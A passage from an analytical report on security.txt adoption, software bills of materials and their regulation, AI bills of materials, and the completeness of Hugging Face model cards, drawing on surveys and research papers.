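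The national figures show no jump after the mandate either. In late 2022, 61,819 .nl sites, or 1.3 per cent, had the file. A government campaign aimed at businesses began around then, and by the time the mandate took effect, more than 88,000 Dutch domains had the file. SIDN put the share at 2.2 per cent of .nl sites in January 2024, which is about 105,000 if the total number had not changed. On these rough numbers, growth slowed a little after the mandate. This is unsurprising because public bodies run only a small part of any country's web.

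The American record explains even less. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency drafted a directive that would have required every federal agency to publish the file within 180 days. Two years later, Poteat and Li described the file only as recommended for agencies. A recommendation can still work on a small group of public bodies. *The Swiss security.txt landscape* (daniiiol, 2026) found that 21 of Switzerland's 26 cantons had published a security contact by 2026.

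The Czech lead probably comes from an online shop platform. Poteat and Li found about 700 sites whose files listed Czech as a preferred language, but those sites shared only about eight different files. They traced the pattern to Shoptet, a Czech company that hosts online shops and whose customers' sites had identical files. Such a default would greatly raise the Czech share in a survey of business and shopping sites. It would also explain Slovakia's share if the same platforms serve shops there. This is an inference, because the Shoptet evidence dates from 2020 and 2021 and Dataprovider.com did not break its results down by host, but none of these surveys mentions a mandate in either country.

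Other defaults have produced as much adoption or more. Findlay and Abdou found clusters of files that seemed to come from the shop platforms Shopify and Salla. In Helme's scan, 285,620 sites use a header to ask browsers to report network errors, almost entirely because Cloudflare, a company whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, turns it on by default. By contrast, owners of sites built with Drupal, a free publishing system, have to install a security.txt module themselves. About 8,000 to 9,000 sites were running one release of that module in October 2026.

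Dutch registrars, the companies that sell domain names, have tried to make the file easier to publish. By October 2024 they had released a plugin for WordPress, the most widely used free publishing system, and two popular hosting control panels had added support. SIDN's *Getting from an IP address to a cybersecurity officer* reports that 2.66 per cent of .nl domains had the file that month, and describes plans to pay registrars a rebate for domains with valid files. Owners still have to switch the file on in their control panel, which may be why the Dutch share remained far below the Czech one.

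Legal requirements seem to have influenced some large German companies. Of the eight that answered questions from Neef and colleagues, two named legal compliance as a benefit of having a process for receiving vulnerability reports. One of the two said its main goal was to comply with two European Union laws, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, and it published its security.txt file while it was still building its process for handling reports. However, famesystems notes that a security.txt file does not by itself satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act.

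### Neglected files and expiry dates

Website operators pasted in false P3P codes because the codes kept browsers from blocking their cookies. A false security contact brings no comparable benefit, and the errors in security.txt files look like carelessness. Findlay and Abdou found 900 files with no contact and 56 that gave security@example.com, the placeholder from the instructions. URIports' two surveys show how common the smaller mistakes are.

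| Share of files (%) | April 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the standard | 19 | 44 |
| No expiry date | 46 | 45 |
| Expiry date already past | 18 | 13 |
| Expiry date too far ahead | 23 | 20 |
| "Acknowledgments" field misspelled | 12 | 10 |
| Canonical address does not match (where given) | 29 | 26 |
| Signed | 10 | 11 |
| Signature validated (where signed) | 40 | 50 |

The share of files that meet the standard more than doubled, while most individual errors became only slightly less common. Part of the gain may come from a change in the test, since the 2024 survey found incorrect line endings in 31 per cent of files and the 2025 survey does not mention the problem.

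Many of these errors matter only to software. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lists an email address in its file without the required "mailto:" prefix, but a person can still use the address. The file also expires in 2030, though the standard recommends an expiry date less than a year away. Signatures matter less than the specification implies, because few people use the keys. SIDN once published an encryption key of this type, found that people reporting flaws didn't use it, and removed it. The new standard later prompted its staff to bring it back.

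A security.txt file has an expiry date, so if its owner neglects it, any reader or scanner can identify it as stale once that date passes. Contacts go out of date when people leave and companies close mailboxes, and an undated file doesn't show this. For example, a P3P policy pasted in and forgotten in 2003 looked the same in 2010 as one that its owner had reviewed that morning.

Poteat and Li doubted that the expiry date field was worth the trouble. Only 1.7 per cent of the sites they found with a security.txt file had included a date, and they inferred that organisations thought the upkeep outweighed the risk. But the requirement was new then, and HTTP Archive found a date in 75 per cent of files in 2025, up from about half the year before.

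The study's data also help to show why the file has an expiry date. Over the 15 months, 14.4 per cent of sites with a file changed it, and about a third of those changes altered the contact. So roughly one site in 20 updated its contact, not counting any whose contact changed but whose owners forgot to update the file. A yearly check seems about right for that rate, and it takes a few minutes.

The expiry date works only if renewing it makes someone check the contact. Some owners avoid renewing it by choosing a distant year, and Findlay and Abdou found files dated 2099 and 2222. Among the files that had expired or were about to, they also found 34 that were apparently a default from the teaching platform Moodle. A host could prevent expiry by having its software move the date forward automatically, but then a current date would be evidence only that the software was still running. Better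 tools remind the owner to renew. Johnson shows programmers how to add a check to their site's tests, and the Dutch registrars planned for their WordPress plugin to warn owners when the date passes.

### Whether reports get through

Organisations that send warnings in bulk use the file. The Digital Trust Center processed 157,000 reports of weak or threatened systems between 2021 and 2023, and takes contacts from security.txt where it can. The German government's scanning project, Cyberdome, sends its findings to the contact in the file. A public search tool, *Asset Ownership & Security Contact Lookup*, treats the file as a high-confidence source. The file also supplies addresses that are hard to get elsewhere. Findlay and Abdou looked up sites with a security.txt file in the public register of domain owners and retrieved 2,477 abuse contacts, none of which matched the contact in the file.

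There is less evidence that anyone answers messages sent to these contacts. Neef and colleagues tried to send a questionnaire to security teams at 36 companies. Ten of the companies had published an address, in a security.txt file or elsewhere on their sites. For the other 26, the researchers guessed a security@ address, and twelve of those messages bounced. All four completed questionnaires came from the ten companies with published addresses. These numbers are very small, and a company may treat a survey differently from a vulnerability report.

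*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) reports a larger test of contact files in general, in which warnings went to addresses taken partly from ads.txt and a related file. About 20 per cent of the warnings failed to arrive, a lower rate than in earlier studies. Of roughly 1,500 recipients who read the message, 215 replied, but 147 of the replies were apparently templates. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying. Neither study shows whether a security.txt file gets flaws fixed sooner.

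Publishing a contact also creates work for whoever reads the mail. In Poteat and Li's data, 5.2 per cent of sites that had posted a file later removed it while staying online, and some others wrote their addresses in a broken-up form that address-harvesting programs tend to miss. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data-transfer program, refuse vulnerability reports by email because they lose track of them, and they ask reporters not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. However, three of the five German companies that estimated the quality of their reports said at least 80 per cent were valid. SIDN's security officer, Melvin Elderman, warned that a file with no process for handling reports will disappoint people, though he thought a monitored mailbox and a promise to respond within a week were enough.

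### Is 1 or 2 per cent a failure?

Low presence matters less here than it did for DNSSEC or HTTPS, because a security.txt file is useful as soon as one researcher looks for it, whether or not other sites have one, and most small sites probably receive few reports. If a shop runs on a hosted platform, usually the platform's engineers can fix a flaw, so one file copied to thousands of shops can be correct for all of them. The Czech default may have enabled more people to reach someone able to help than a campaign to have each shopkeeper write a file would have.

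Many large companies with a security.txt file were already reachable, so high adoption among them is less of a success than it looks. Nine of the ten German companies with a file in 2023 also had a public programme for receiving reports. The clearest gain was at seven companies where Neef and colleagues found neither a file nor a programme in 2023. By 2025 these companies had a file but still no programme. The gap among device makers is more worrying, because a flaw in a library such as libexpat can affect many of their products at once, and whoever finds it may have to track down a contact at each company.

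## Software bills of materials (SBOMs)

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software in a format that other software can read. When a company receives a report about a flaw in a library such as libexpat, its engineers can search its SBOMs to find which products contain the library. Anyone can write a security.txt file in a few minutes, but an SBOM can run to more than a thousand entries, so almost everyone uses a tool to generate it.

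### What an SBOM lists

Suppose a hospital buys a program for booking appointments. If the program were very small, its SBOM might list three components:

| Component | Version | Supplier | Included by |
|---|---|---|---|
| date-picker | 1.8.0 | Example Widgets | the booking program |
| report-maker | 3.1.2 | Example Reports | the booking program |
| log4j-core | 2.14.1 | Apache Software Foundation | report-maker |

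The first two are fictional, but Log4j is a real library that programs use to record events. The vendor of the booking program did not choose Log4j and may not know it is there, because it came with report-maker. Programmers call such a component a transitive dependency. The two components the vendor chose directly are top-level dependencies.

In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server by getting Log4j to record specially written text. A hospital with the SBOM could run a scanner that compares each name and version in it with a database of known flaws. The scanner would flag Log4j 2.14.1, and the hospital could take the program offline or demand an update that day. Without the SBOM, the hospital would have to ask the vendor, who might have to ask the makers of report-maker. *Policy-Driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*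 (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) uses the same incident to explain why SBOMs matter.

The scanner needs the version as well as the name. If the entry said only "log4j-core", the scanner would have to flag every program that uses the library or risk missing the vulnerable ones. Even if both name and version match, the hospital may not be in danger, because the booking program may never run the faulty code. A companion format called VEX lets a vendor state whether a known flaw can be exploited in its product.

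### SPDX and CycloneDX

Most SBOMs use one of two formats. SPDX, the older one, grew out of efforts to track open-source licences. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports large open-source projects, backs SPDX, which became an international standard in 2021. CycloneDX began in 2017 at OWASP, a non-profit devoted to software security, and the standards body Ecma International has since published a version of it. The latest versions of the two formats can do the same security work but use different vocabularies, according to *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025).

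Both formats survived partly because the US government, the customer best placed to choose between them, accepted either. Many generators can write both, so vendors lose little by supporting both, and readers have to handle the differences. The government also accepted a third format, SWID tags, but few people use it for whole SBOMs, so official acceptance alone was not enough for wide adoption.

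Neither SPDX nor CycloneDX is clearly the more common SBOM format. In *Wild SBOMs*, Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli collected SBOM files from public code and found that 74 per cent were CycloneDX files encoded in JSON. But Novikov and colleagues counted only files that projects had made for security or licensing purposes, and found 336 in SPDX and 284 in CycloneDX.

Translating between the formats loses information because their fields do not correspond one to one. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (Mirakhorli, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found 15 tools that convert, merge or compare SBOMs. Many convert through their own intermediate format, and since neither standard specifies which fields are equivalent, each tool's developers have to decide how to match them.

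Even when two tools use the same format, one may not be able to make full use of the other's SBOMs. *SBOMproof* (2025) describes SPDX files from one tool that had to be rewritten, still in SPDX, before another tool's scanner could find the vulnerabilities in the software they listed. The rewriting helped a great deal, but it could not restore information the first tool had left out. Microsoft's generator, for example, omits the version of the Linux operating system a package came from, which scanners need to find some flaws.

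A generator may produce different results in SPDX and CycloneDX. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, compared gh-sbom, a command-line tool from GitHub, with a popular generator called Syft. On C and C++ projects, the two tools agreed on 32 per cent of packages when both wrote SPDX and 9 per cent when both wrote CycloneDX, partly because gh-sbom uses a different data source for each format.

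### The US attestation rule

The federal rule that drew so much attention to SBOMs did not require them. It followed the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to network software that federal agencies used. President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. According to the White House's budget office, OMB (2022), the order required the government to buy only securely developed software and told the standards agency NIST to identify secure development practices.

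The order also had the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) define the least that an SBOM should contain. NTIA's *The Minimum Elements* appeared that July. It asks for seven pieces of data:

- the supplier of each component
- the component's name
- its version
- another unique identifier, such as a package address
- its relationship to the other components
- the author of the SBOM
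- the date and time of writing.

An SBOM must also be machine-readable, though NTIA did not endorse any one format. The document covers practices such as how often to update an SBOM.

OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), known as M-22-18, made the order a condition of purchase. Before using a company's software, an agency had to obtain a self-attestation, the company's own statement that it followed a list of secure development practices. A company that could not attest to every practice could explain the gaps and submit a plan to close them. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM, depending on how critical the software was. The memorandum states only that one "may be required by the agency", although academic papers, including one by Soeiro and colleagues, often describe SBOMs as mandatory for federal suppliers.

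Agencies were to collect attestations for critical software by 11 June 2023. Two days before, OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (M-23-16, 2023) postponed the deadline to three months after OMB approved a standard form, and set it at six months after approval for all other software. It also exempted free software and other companies' components inside a product. The formal sanction was severe, since an agency had to stop using a company's software if the company could neither attest nor give a satisfactory explanation.

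The form came out in March 2024, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, so the later deadline fell around September of that year. The full duty then lasted about sixteen months. On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), or M-26-05, withdrew both memoranda. The position on SBOMs hardly changed:

| | Under M-22-18 and M-23-16 | Since 23 January 2026 |
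|---|---|---|
| Vendor's self-attestation | Agencies had to collect it | Agencies may ask for it |
| SBOM | Agencies could ask for it | Agencies may ask for it |
| Agency's inventory of its own software | Required | Required |

OMB now advises agencies that want SBOMs for cloud services to ask for one covering the system that customers use. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* notes that vendors will have to follow each agency's policy separately.

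### Duties in Europe and for medical devices

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of most hardware and software sold in the EU to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The act came into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting from 11 September 2026, and most other requirements, including the one for SBOMs, apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

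A manufacturer does not have to publish its SBOM, but the authorities can demand to see it. The SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, so the booking program's SBOM could list report-maker and omit Log4j. The hospital would then have to check report-maker's own SBOM, if one exists and the hospital can get it. The NTIA's minimum elements have a similar weakness, since they ask for top-level dependencies with enough detail to trace the rest.

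In the United States, medical devices have had a stricter rule since March 2023. A company that wants to sell a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM covering its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. OMB's withdrawal did not affect this rule, which comes from a statute. Device makers have much more reason to comply than most software vendors, because the agency requires the SBOM before a device can go on sale and can reject an application without one.

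### How many projects publish an SBOM

Few open-source projects deliberately publish an SBOM. Novikov and colleagues searched the source code and latest releases of 26,823 repositories, the online folders where projects keep their code. Nearly all were among the most popular on GitHub in their programming language. The researchers counted only "policy-driven" SBOMs, those made for security or licensing purposes, and excluded test files, SBOMs that came with other people's code and files that gave only the project's own licence. They found 620 such SBOMs in 152 repositories, or 0.56 per cent of those searched. About half of the files were in projects written in the language Go.

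The filters relied largely on file names and may have removed some genuine SBOMs. A hand check of 100 of the files they kept found none that should have been removed. The search also could not find SBOMs that companies give to their customers privately, which is a larger gap. In a Linux Foundation survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of 341 organisations were carrying out or planning an SBOM strategy. Planning is easier than publishing, but a company could also carry out its plan in full without any file appearing on GitHub.

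Soeiro and colleagues searched far more widely, in an archive of public source code called Software Heritage. They found 78,612 different SBOM files, with copies in more than 94 million repositories, or about 1,200 repositories per file. Many of these repositories probably contain an SBOM only because they copied a project that had one, so counting them all as adopters would overstate adoption, as counting every Shoptet customer would for security.txt.

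*The SBOM Gap*, a paper by Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues for the 2026 SANER software-engineering conference, studied more than 3,100 GitHub repositories and confirmed SBOMs in 261, or about 8 per cent. This is far above the figure from Novikov and colleagues, probably because the two teams chose their repositories differently and counted different things. When Rabbi and colleagues compared the 261 with a sample of projects without SBOMs, maturity and signs of coordination, such as an orderly system for working on several versions of the code at once, predicted adoption better than the amount of development activity or the complexity of the code.

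This is only a correlation, but it is plausible given the work involved. An SBOM goes out of date when a project changes its components, so someone has to be responsible for producing a new one with each release. That is easier to arrange in a project with a settled release process, which can add it as a step, than in a busy project without one.

### Why automatic SBOMs miss the minimum

GitHub has removed most of that work. It can now generate an SBOM for any repository with an enabled dependency graph, which is GitHub's record of the components a project uses. The SBOM stays up to date with the graph, and anyone can download it if the repository is public. As a result, many projects have an SBOM even though their maintainers have never thought about SBOMs.

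For *Beyond Compliance* (2026), Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues downloaded 10,000 of these SBOMs from popular, recently active projects, 1,000 for each of ten programming languages. None met the NTIA minimum, because none named the supplier of any component. All of them did include the components' names and identifiers, the relationships between components, the SBOM's author and a timestamp.

In Swift, 98.8 per cent of the SBOMs gave a version for every top-level dependency, compared with 41.4 per cent in Java and 29.9 per cent in Python. When a top-level dependency had no version, GitHub's tool also left out everything that dependency relied on. If the booking program's SBOM had listed report-maker without a version, it would have omitted Log4j.

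These gaps arise because the tool mostly reads the files where programmers list the components their build software should fetch. Those files have to list each component or the program won't build, but they rarely need to include its supplier, and in Python they often don't fix a version either. Wang and colleagues checked 100 Python projects by hand and found that 74 per cent of the packages had no explicit version. For 22 per cent, they could not verify a supplier even after consulting the official package records.

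A generator can look elsewhere for the missing data. Wang and colleagues ran six generators on 3,287 C, C++, Java and Python projects in October 2024 and again a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs. Microsoft's generator filled in the supplier for 79 per cent of packages on average, while GitHub's command-line tool never did. All six filled in every field that the SBOM formats require. However, CycloneDX requires only the format's name and version number, so a file can be valid without listing any components.

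The generators also listed different packages for the same software. On average, the lists from two generators matched on 7.8 per cent of packages for C and C++ projects, 10.1 per cent for Python and 12.8 per cent for Java. These averages somewhat overstate the differences. The score is the number of matching packages divided by the length of the longer list, so a generator that searches more thoroughly lowers it. A few generators that work very differently from the rest also pull the average down. But even the best pair matched on only 64 per cent of packages, for Java projects, and versions of the same generator released a year apart matched on only about half.

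A buyer who receives an SBOM usually has no second list to compare it with, and the supplier may not know that its generator missed something. But unlike many of the false P3P codes, most SBOM errors seem to be honest mistakes, and better generators could fix many of them.

GitHub's SBOMs are useful despite falling short of the minimum. Bhuiyan and colleagues could match them to more known vulnerabilities than SBOMs from three other generators in nearly every programming language. Scanners look up components by package address and version, and GitHub's SBOMs give an address for every top-level dependency. The supplier's name helps someone who wants to contact the supplier, but it matters much less for finding vulnerabilities like Log4Shell.

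### Compliance and security

When OMB withdrew the attestation rule, it wrote that the rule had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". It called the process unproven and burdensome, and said the rule did not address insecure hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements that suited their needs.

SAFECode, an industry body for software security, replied that the attestation had not been especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would already follow the practices and only had to say so, without documenting proof. One attestation worked for the whole government, and agencies short of experts got a common baseline. SAFECode argued that vendors will spend more time on paperwork than before if each agency now writes its own form.

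That argument answers the charge of burden better than the charge that the process was unproven. Attestation imposed little burden partly because vendors did not have to show any evidence, so it also gave agencies little evidence. Still, a company that knowingly lied on the form risked prosecution. Neither OMB nor SAFECode offers data on whether vendors who attested had fewer security failures, and such data would be hard to collect because the requirement was in force so briefly.

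Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* agrees with OMB's criticism of "security theater" but points out that removing paperwork does not improve security. It recommends automated checks built into programmers' workflows, with continuous evidence instead of forms. Sonatype sells tools for this, so it has a financial interest, but the generator studies give its position some support. An agency that applied the NTIA minimum strictly would have rejected all 10,000 SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues downloaded, including those that would have led it directly to a vulnerable component. A better test would be to plant a few known vulnerable components in a copy of the product and see whether the supplier's SBOM reveals them.

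### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is the equivalent of an SBOM for a model, listing details such as the datasets the developer used, the older model it builds on, the licence and the known limitations. Both SPDX and CycloneDX now have fields for this, but few people use them. Novikov and colleagues found no policy-driven files in SPDX 3.0, the version that introduced its AI fields. The official minimum elements for SBOMs do not yet include such fields. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which publishes the latest update to them, notes only that AI systems may need additional elements.

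Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much of such a list a tool could fill in from public information. They started with 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AI bill of materials generator on each. The results varied enormously by field:

| Field | Models with the field filled in (%) |
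|---|---|
| Fields the format requires | 100 |
| Description | 99.99 |
| Licence | 73 |
| Type of tokenizer | 62 |
| Datasets | 39 |
| Technical limitations | 17 |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10 |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.2 |

A tokenizer splits text into pieces for a language model, and software needs to know the tokenizer's type to run the model. That is probably why the tokenizer field is filled in more often than the datasets field. Programmers have to name a program's components before it will build, but a finished model runs without any record of its training data. If the developer does not write the datasets down, an SBOM generator usually has no record of them to read.

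Some of the gaps may exist because the generator missed information that developers had published. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although the developers of well-known models such as Llama publish one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The dataset figure is more believable, because models that were better documented in other ways named a dataset more often. Among models that cited a research paper, 65 per cent named a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

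Developers may have little reason to fill the gaps. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who build them into applications. The publishers most wanted governance tools that would make releasing models easier, while the users wanted better documentation and a clearer view of what each model depends on. Publishers blamed incomplete documentation partly on lack of time. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, so the survey is a rough guide, but Thaler and Aboba found the same mismatch in multicast, where the people who had to do the work were not the ones who benefited.

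Only about three in ten people in either group traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. A model adapted from another adapted model can therefore have the same problem as the booking program, with a flawed dataset two steps back that neither its publisher nor its users know about.

One way to get better data is to record it during training instead of reconstructing it afterwards. AIBoMGen, a tool described by Erfan and colleagues, records the datasets and computing environment as the model trains and signs the result so that others can detect later changes. The developer still has to choose to run it, and it cannot help with the models already on Hugging Face.

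## Model cards: documentation for machine-learning models

A model card explains to people who might use a machine-learning model what it is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it is likely to fail. Model cards are far more common than AI bills of materials, and Hugging Face had more than 1.2 million by 2025. Most of these cards are better at explaining how the model works than when not to use it.

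### The 2019 proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format. Its nine authors, most of whom worked at Google, presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to cases in which people discovered a model's systematic errors only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found as a graduate student at MIT that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

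The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled one in for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What the smile detector's card contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | Type of neural network, developers, year and version |
| Intended use | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people; not for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Gender and age, with a note that skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
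| Metrics | Four error rates, such as the share of real smiles the model misses |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | The error rates for each gender, each age group and each combination |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | No results by skin type; only two gender categories |

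The idea of listing uses to avoid came from warning labels on food and toys. The smile detector's card lists emotion detection as a use to avoid because the people who labelled the photographs judged only whether a face was smiling, and people can smile when they are unhappy.

The card breaks results down by group because an average can hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose a smile detector is right about 98 per cent of 900 younger faces and 68 per cent of 100 older ones. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, and a buyer who sees only that figure won't know that the detector misjudges almost a third of the older faces.

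Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 discrimination suit against General Motors, in which the judges reasoned that the company hired plenty of women and plenty of Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories, so Black women had no chance of a job. Similarly, when the smile detector reported a smile on an older man's face, it was wrong much more often than for any other group.

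A second example card covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The model's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth treated them much more evenly. A card written for the first version would describe the fifth inaccurately, so each release needs a new card.

Mitchell and colleagues thought publishers might gain from writing model cards because well-informed users could compare models, which is a mild form of the unravelling argument. But they conceded that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and that no standard format was likely to prevent misleading results soon. They also recommended outside audits.

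### How the card became a web page

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, where the model card is now a file that accompanies the model. People also use the term for the system cards that AI companies publish. For example, Free Systems' website *Model Cards* turns the release documents of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 into trading cards. From here on, "model card" means the page on Hugging Face.

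On Hugging Face, a model's card is the README file in its repository, which the site displays as the model's page. Programmers were already used to writing a README to introduce their code. The card is the first thing a visitor sees, so a publisher who wants anyone to use the model has a reason to write something there, whether or not other publishers do.

A model card can start with a block of metadata that names the model's licence, language, task and software library. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the task label helps users find a model by what it does and helps software load it. A publisher who fills in this block benefits immediately, much as a newspaper did when it posted an ads.txt file.

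Software also writes parts of many cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards from October 2022 and found that 639 had a section on environmental impact. In 542 of these, the text matched a template from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that train a model and write part of its card. Hugging Face also offers a template and a form-based writing tool for publishers who write their own cards.

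The share of models with a card has grown from 43 per cent in the data from Liang and colleagues to 67 per cent of the 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). The median card had about 238 words. A few very long cards, the longest at about 2.8 million words, raised the mean to 436. The shortest card had 11 characters.

The lack of cards matters less than these figures suggest, because many models without one have few users. In 2022, the 43 per cent of models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models had a card in January 2026.

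Many models on the site are adaptations of other models. Laufer and colleagues traced families of models and found that an adapted model's card tends to be shorter than its parent's and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. This makes it even harder to trace an inherited flaw back through a model's ancestors.

### What the cards leave out

Liang and colleagues used keywords to work out which sections each card contained:

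| Section | All 32,111 cards (%) | 100 most-downloaded models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 47 |
| Citation | 14 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2 | 9 |

The existing sections often lacked what Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, without results by group. Only 8 per cent of the sections on uses described misuse or uses to avoid. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89 per cent of limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not meant for production. Such a disclaimer may protect the publisher but doesn't help a reader predict when the model will fail.

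Later audits found fuller cards in much smaller samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards and found that more than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation, about 60 per cent mentioned bias, and roughly the same share mentioned uses to avoid, though often superficially. About 20 per cent covered interpretability, or how people can understand why the model gives the answers it does.

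Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 section names in the documents they analysed. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight. A person can cope with this variation, but a program that compares thousands of cards will miss a lot of information. The percentages in these audits are also less certain, because a keyword search can overlook a section with an unusual title.

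Chae and colleagues audited the 500 most downloaded models. They found safety-related terms in 75 per cent of cases and an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model, in 21 per cent. The first figure overstates how many models had meaningful safety documentation, since a single keyword was enough to count. Many cards included a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or the conditions under which its safeguards fail.

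Close reading of the cards gives similar results. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten cards against 43 ethical requirements, which it drew mostly from published guidelines. All ten cards explained the quality of the model's data, training or results, and six assessed the risks of using it. The cards contained little about fairness, explainability or users' autonomy. The sample is tiny, but five of the cards came from a list that earlier researchers had praised, so typical cards are probably worse.

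### Whom the cards serve

Model cards mainly serve other developers. They usually give the model's task, its size, the hardware it requires and instructions for loading it, all of which a developer needs to build software with it. A company choosing a model to screen job applications would find the number of training rounds more easily than the error rate for older applicants. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped to inform policymakers and the people a model affects, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to know which model the company used, and therefore which card to read.

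Demand from readers only partly explains which fields developers fill in, because the well-filled fields also take the least work. In 2022 the most common topic in training sections was the settings of the training run, which the developer had to choose anyway. To report an error rate for each age group, someone has to build a test set labeled with ages. The environmental sections are good evidence that effort matters. Few developers wrote one by hand, but the section appeared when a tool measured the emissions and wrote the text.

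Tools may also be able to write the rest of the card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 models from their accompanying files and research papers. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. The generated text differed most from the original cards in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. The associated paper was the most useful input, but many models on Hugging Face don't have one. The 48 models were also an easy test, since Toma and colleagues chose them for their long, detailed cards.

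A language model could also produce a plausible limitations section for a model that nobody has tested. More model cards would then include the section, but readers would find it harder to tell which publishers had looked for limitations. Hugging Face's user research found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. They require the writer to imagine what strangers will do with the model and to admit that some of those uses will go badly.

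That admission may drive users away, which is the disclosure penalty again, although a section may also be blank because nobody ran the tests. Chae and colleagues found that safety documentation varied by developer, while downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. Meta and Google covered many safety topics, while Alibaba's Qwen models covered few and remained very popular. Evidently, too few users avoid models without safety sections to change what large developers write.

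### Does a better card bring more users?

Liang and colleagues tested this on 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, choosing ones that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for these models, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes of work each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. It then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that did not get new cards.

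Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 11 to 48 per cent), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 per cent, slightly less than the 2.4 per cent for their comparison group. Downloads of all 42 models rose by about 12 per cent, with most of the increase in the second batch.

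Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. With so few models, chance is at least as good an explanation for the difference between the batches. The experiment provides some evidence that cards attract users, and even a modest gain would justify 40 minutes of work. But someone would need to repeat it with hundreds of models to measure the size of the effect.

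Wu and colleagues had far more data but did not run an experiment. They compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models on Hugging Face in February 2026 with the bottom 80 per cent. When popularity was measured by downloads, the median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. The groups overlap a good deal, and a randomly chosen card from the popular group would be longer than one from the other group only about 65 per cent of the time.

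Card length was also the most useful of 26 features for predicting which models were popular. Wu and colleagues say their results are not causal, so they do not show that lengthening a card would make a model popular. A well-known company may attract users by its name and also employ people to write documentation, and Wu and colleagues could not fully control for reputation. Popularity can also lead to longer cards, since a developer whose model gains many users has good reason to answer their questions in the card.

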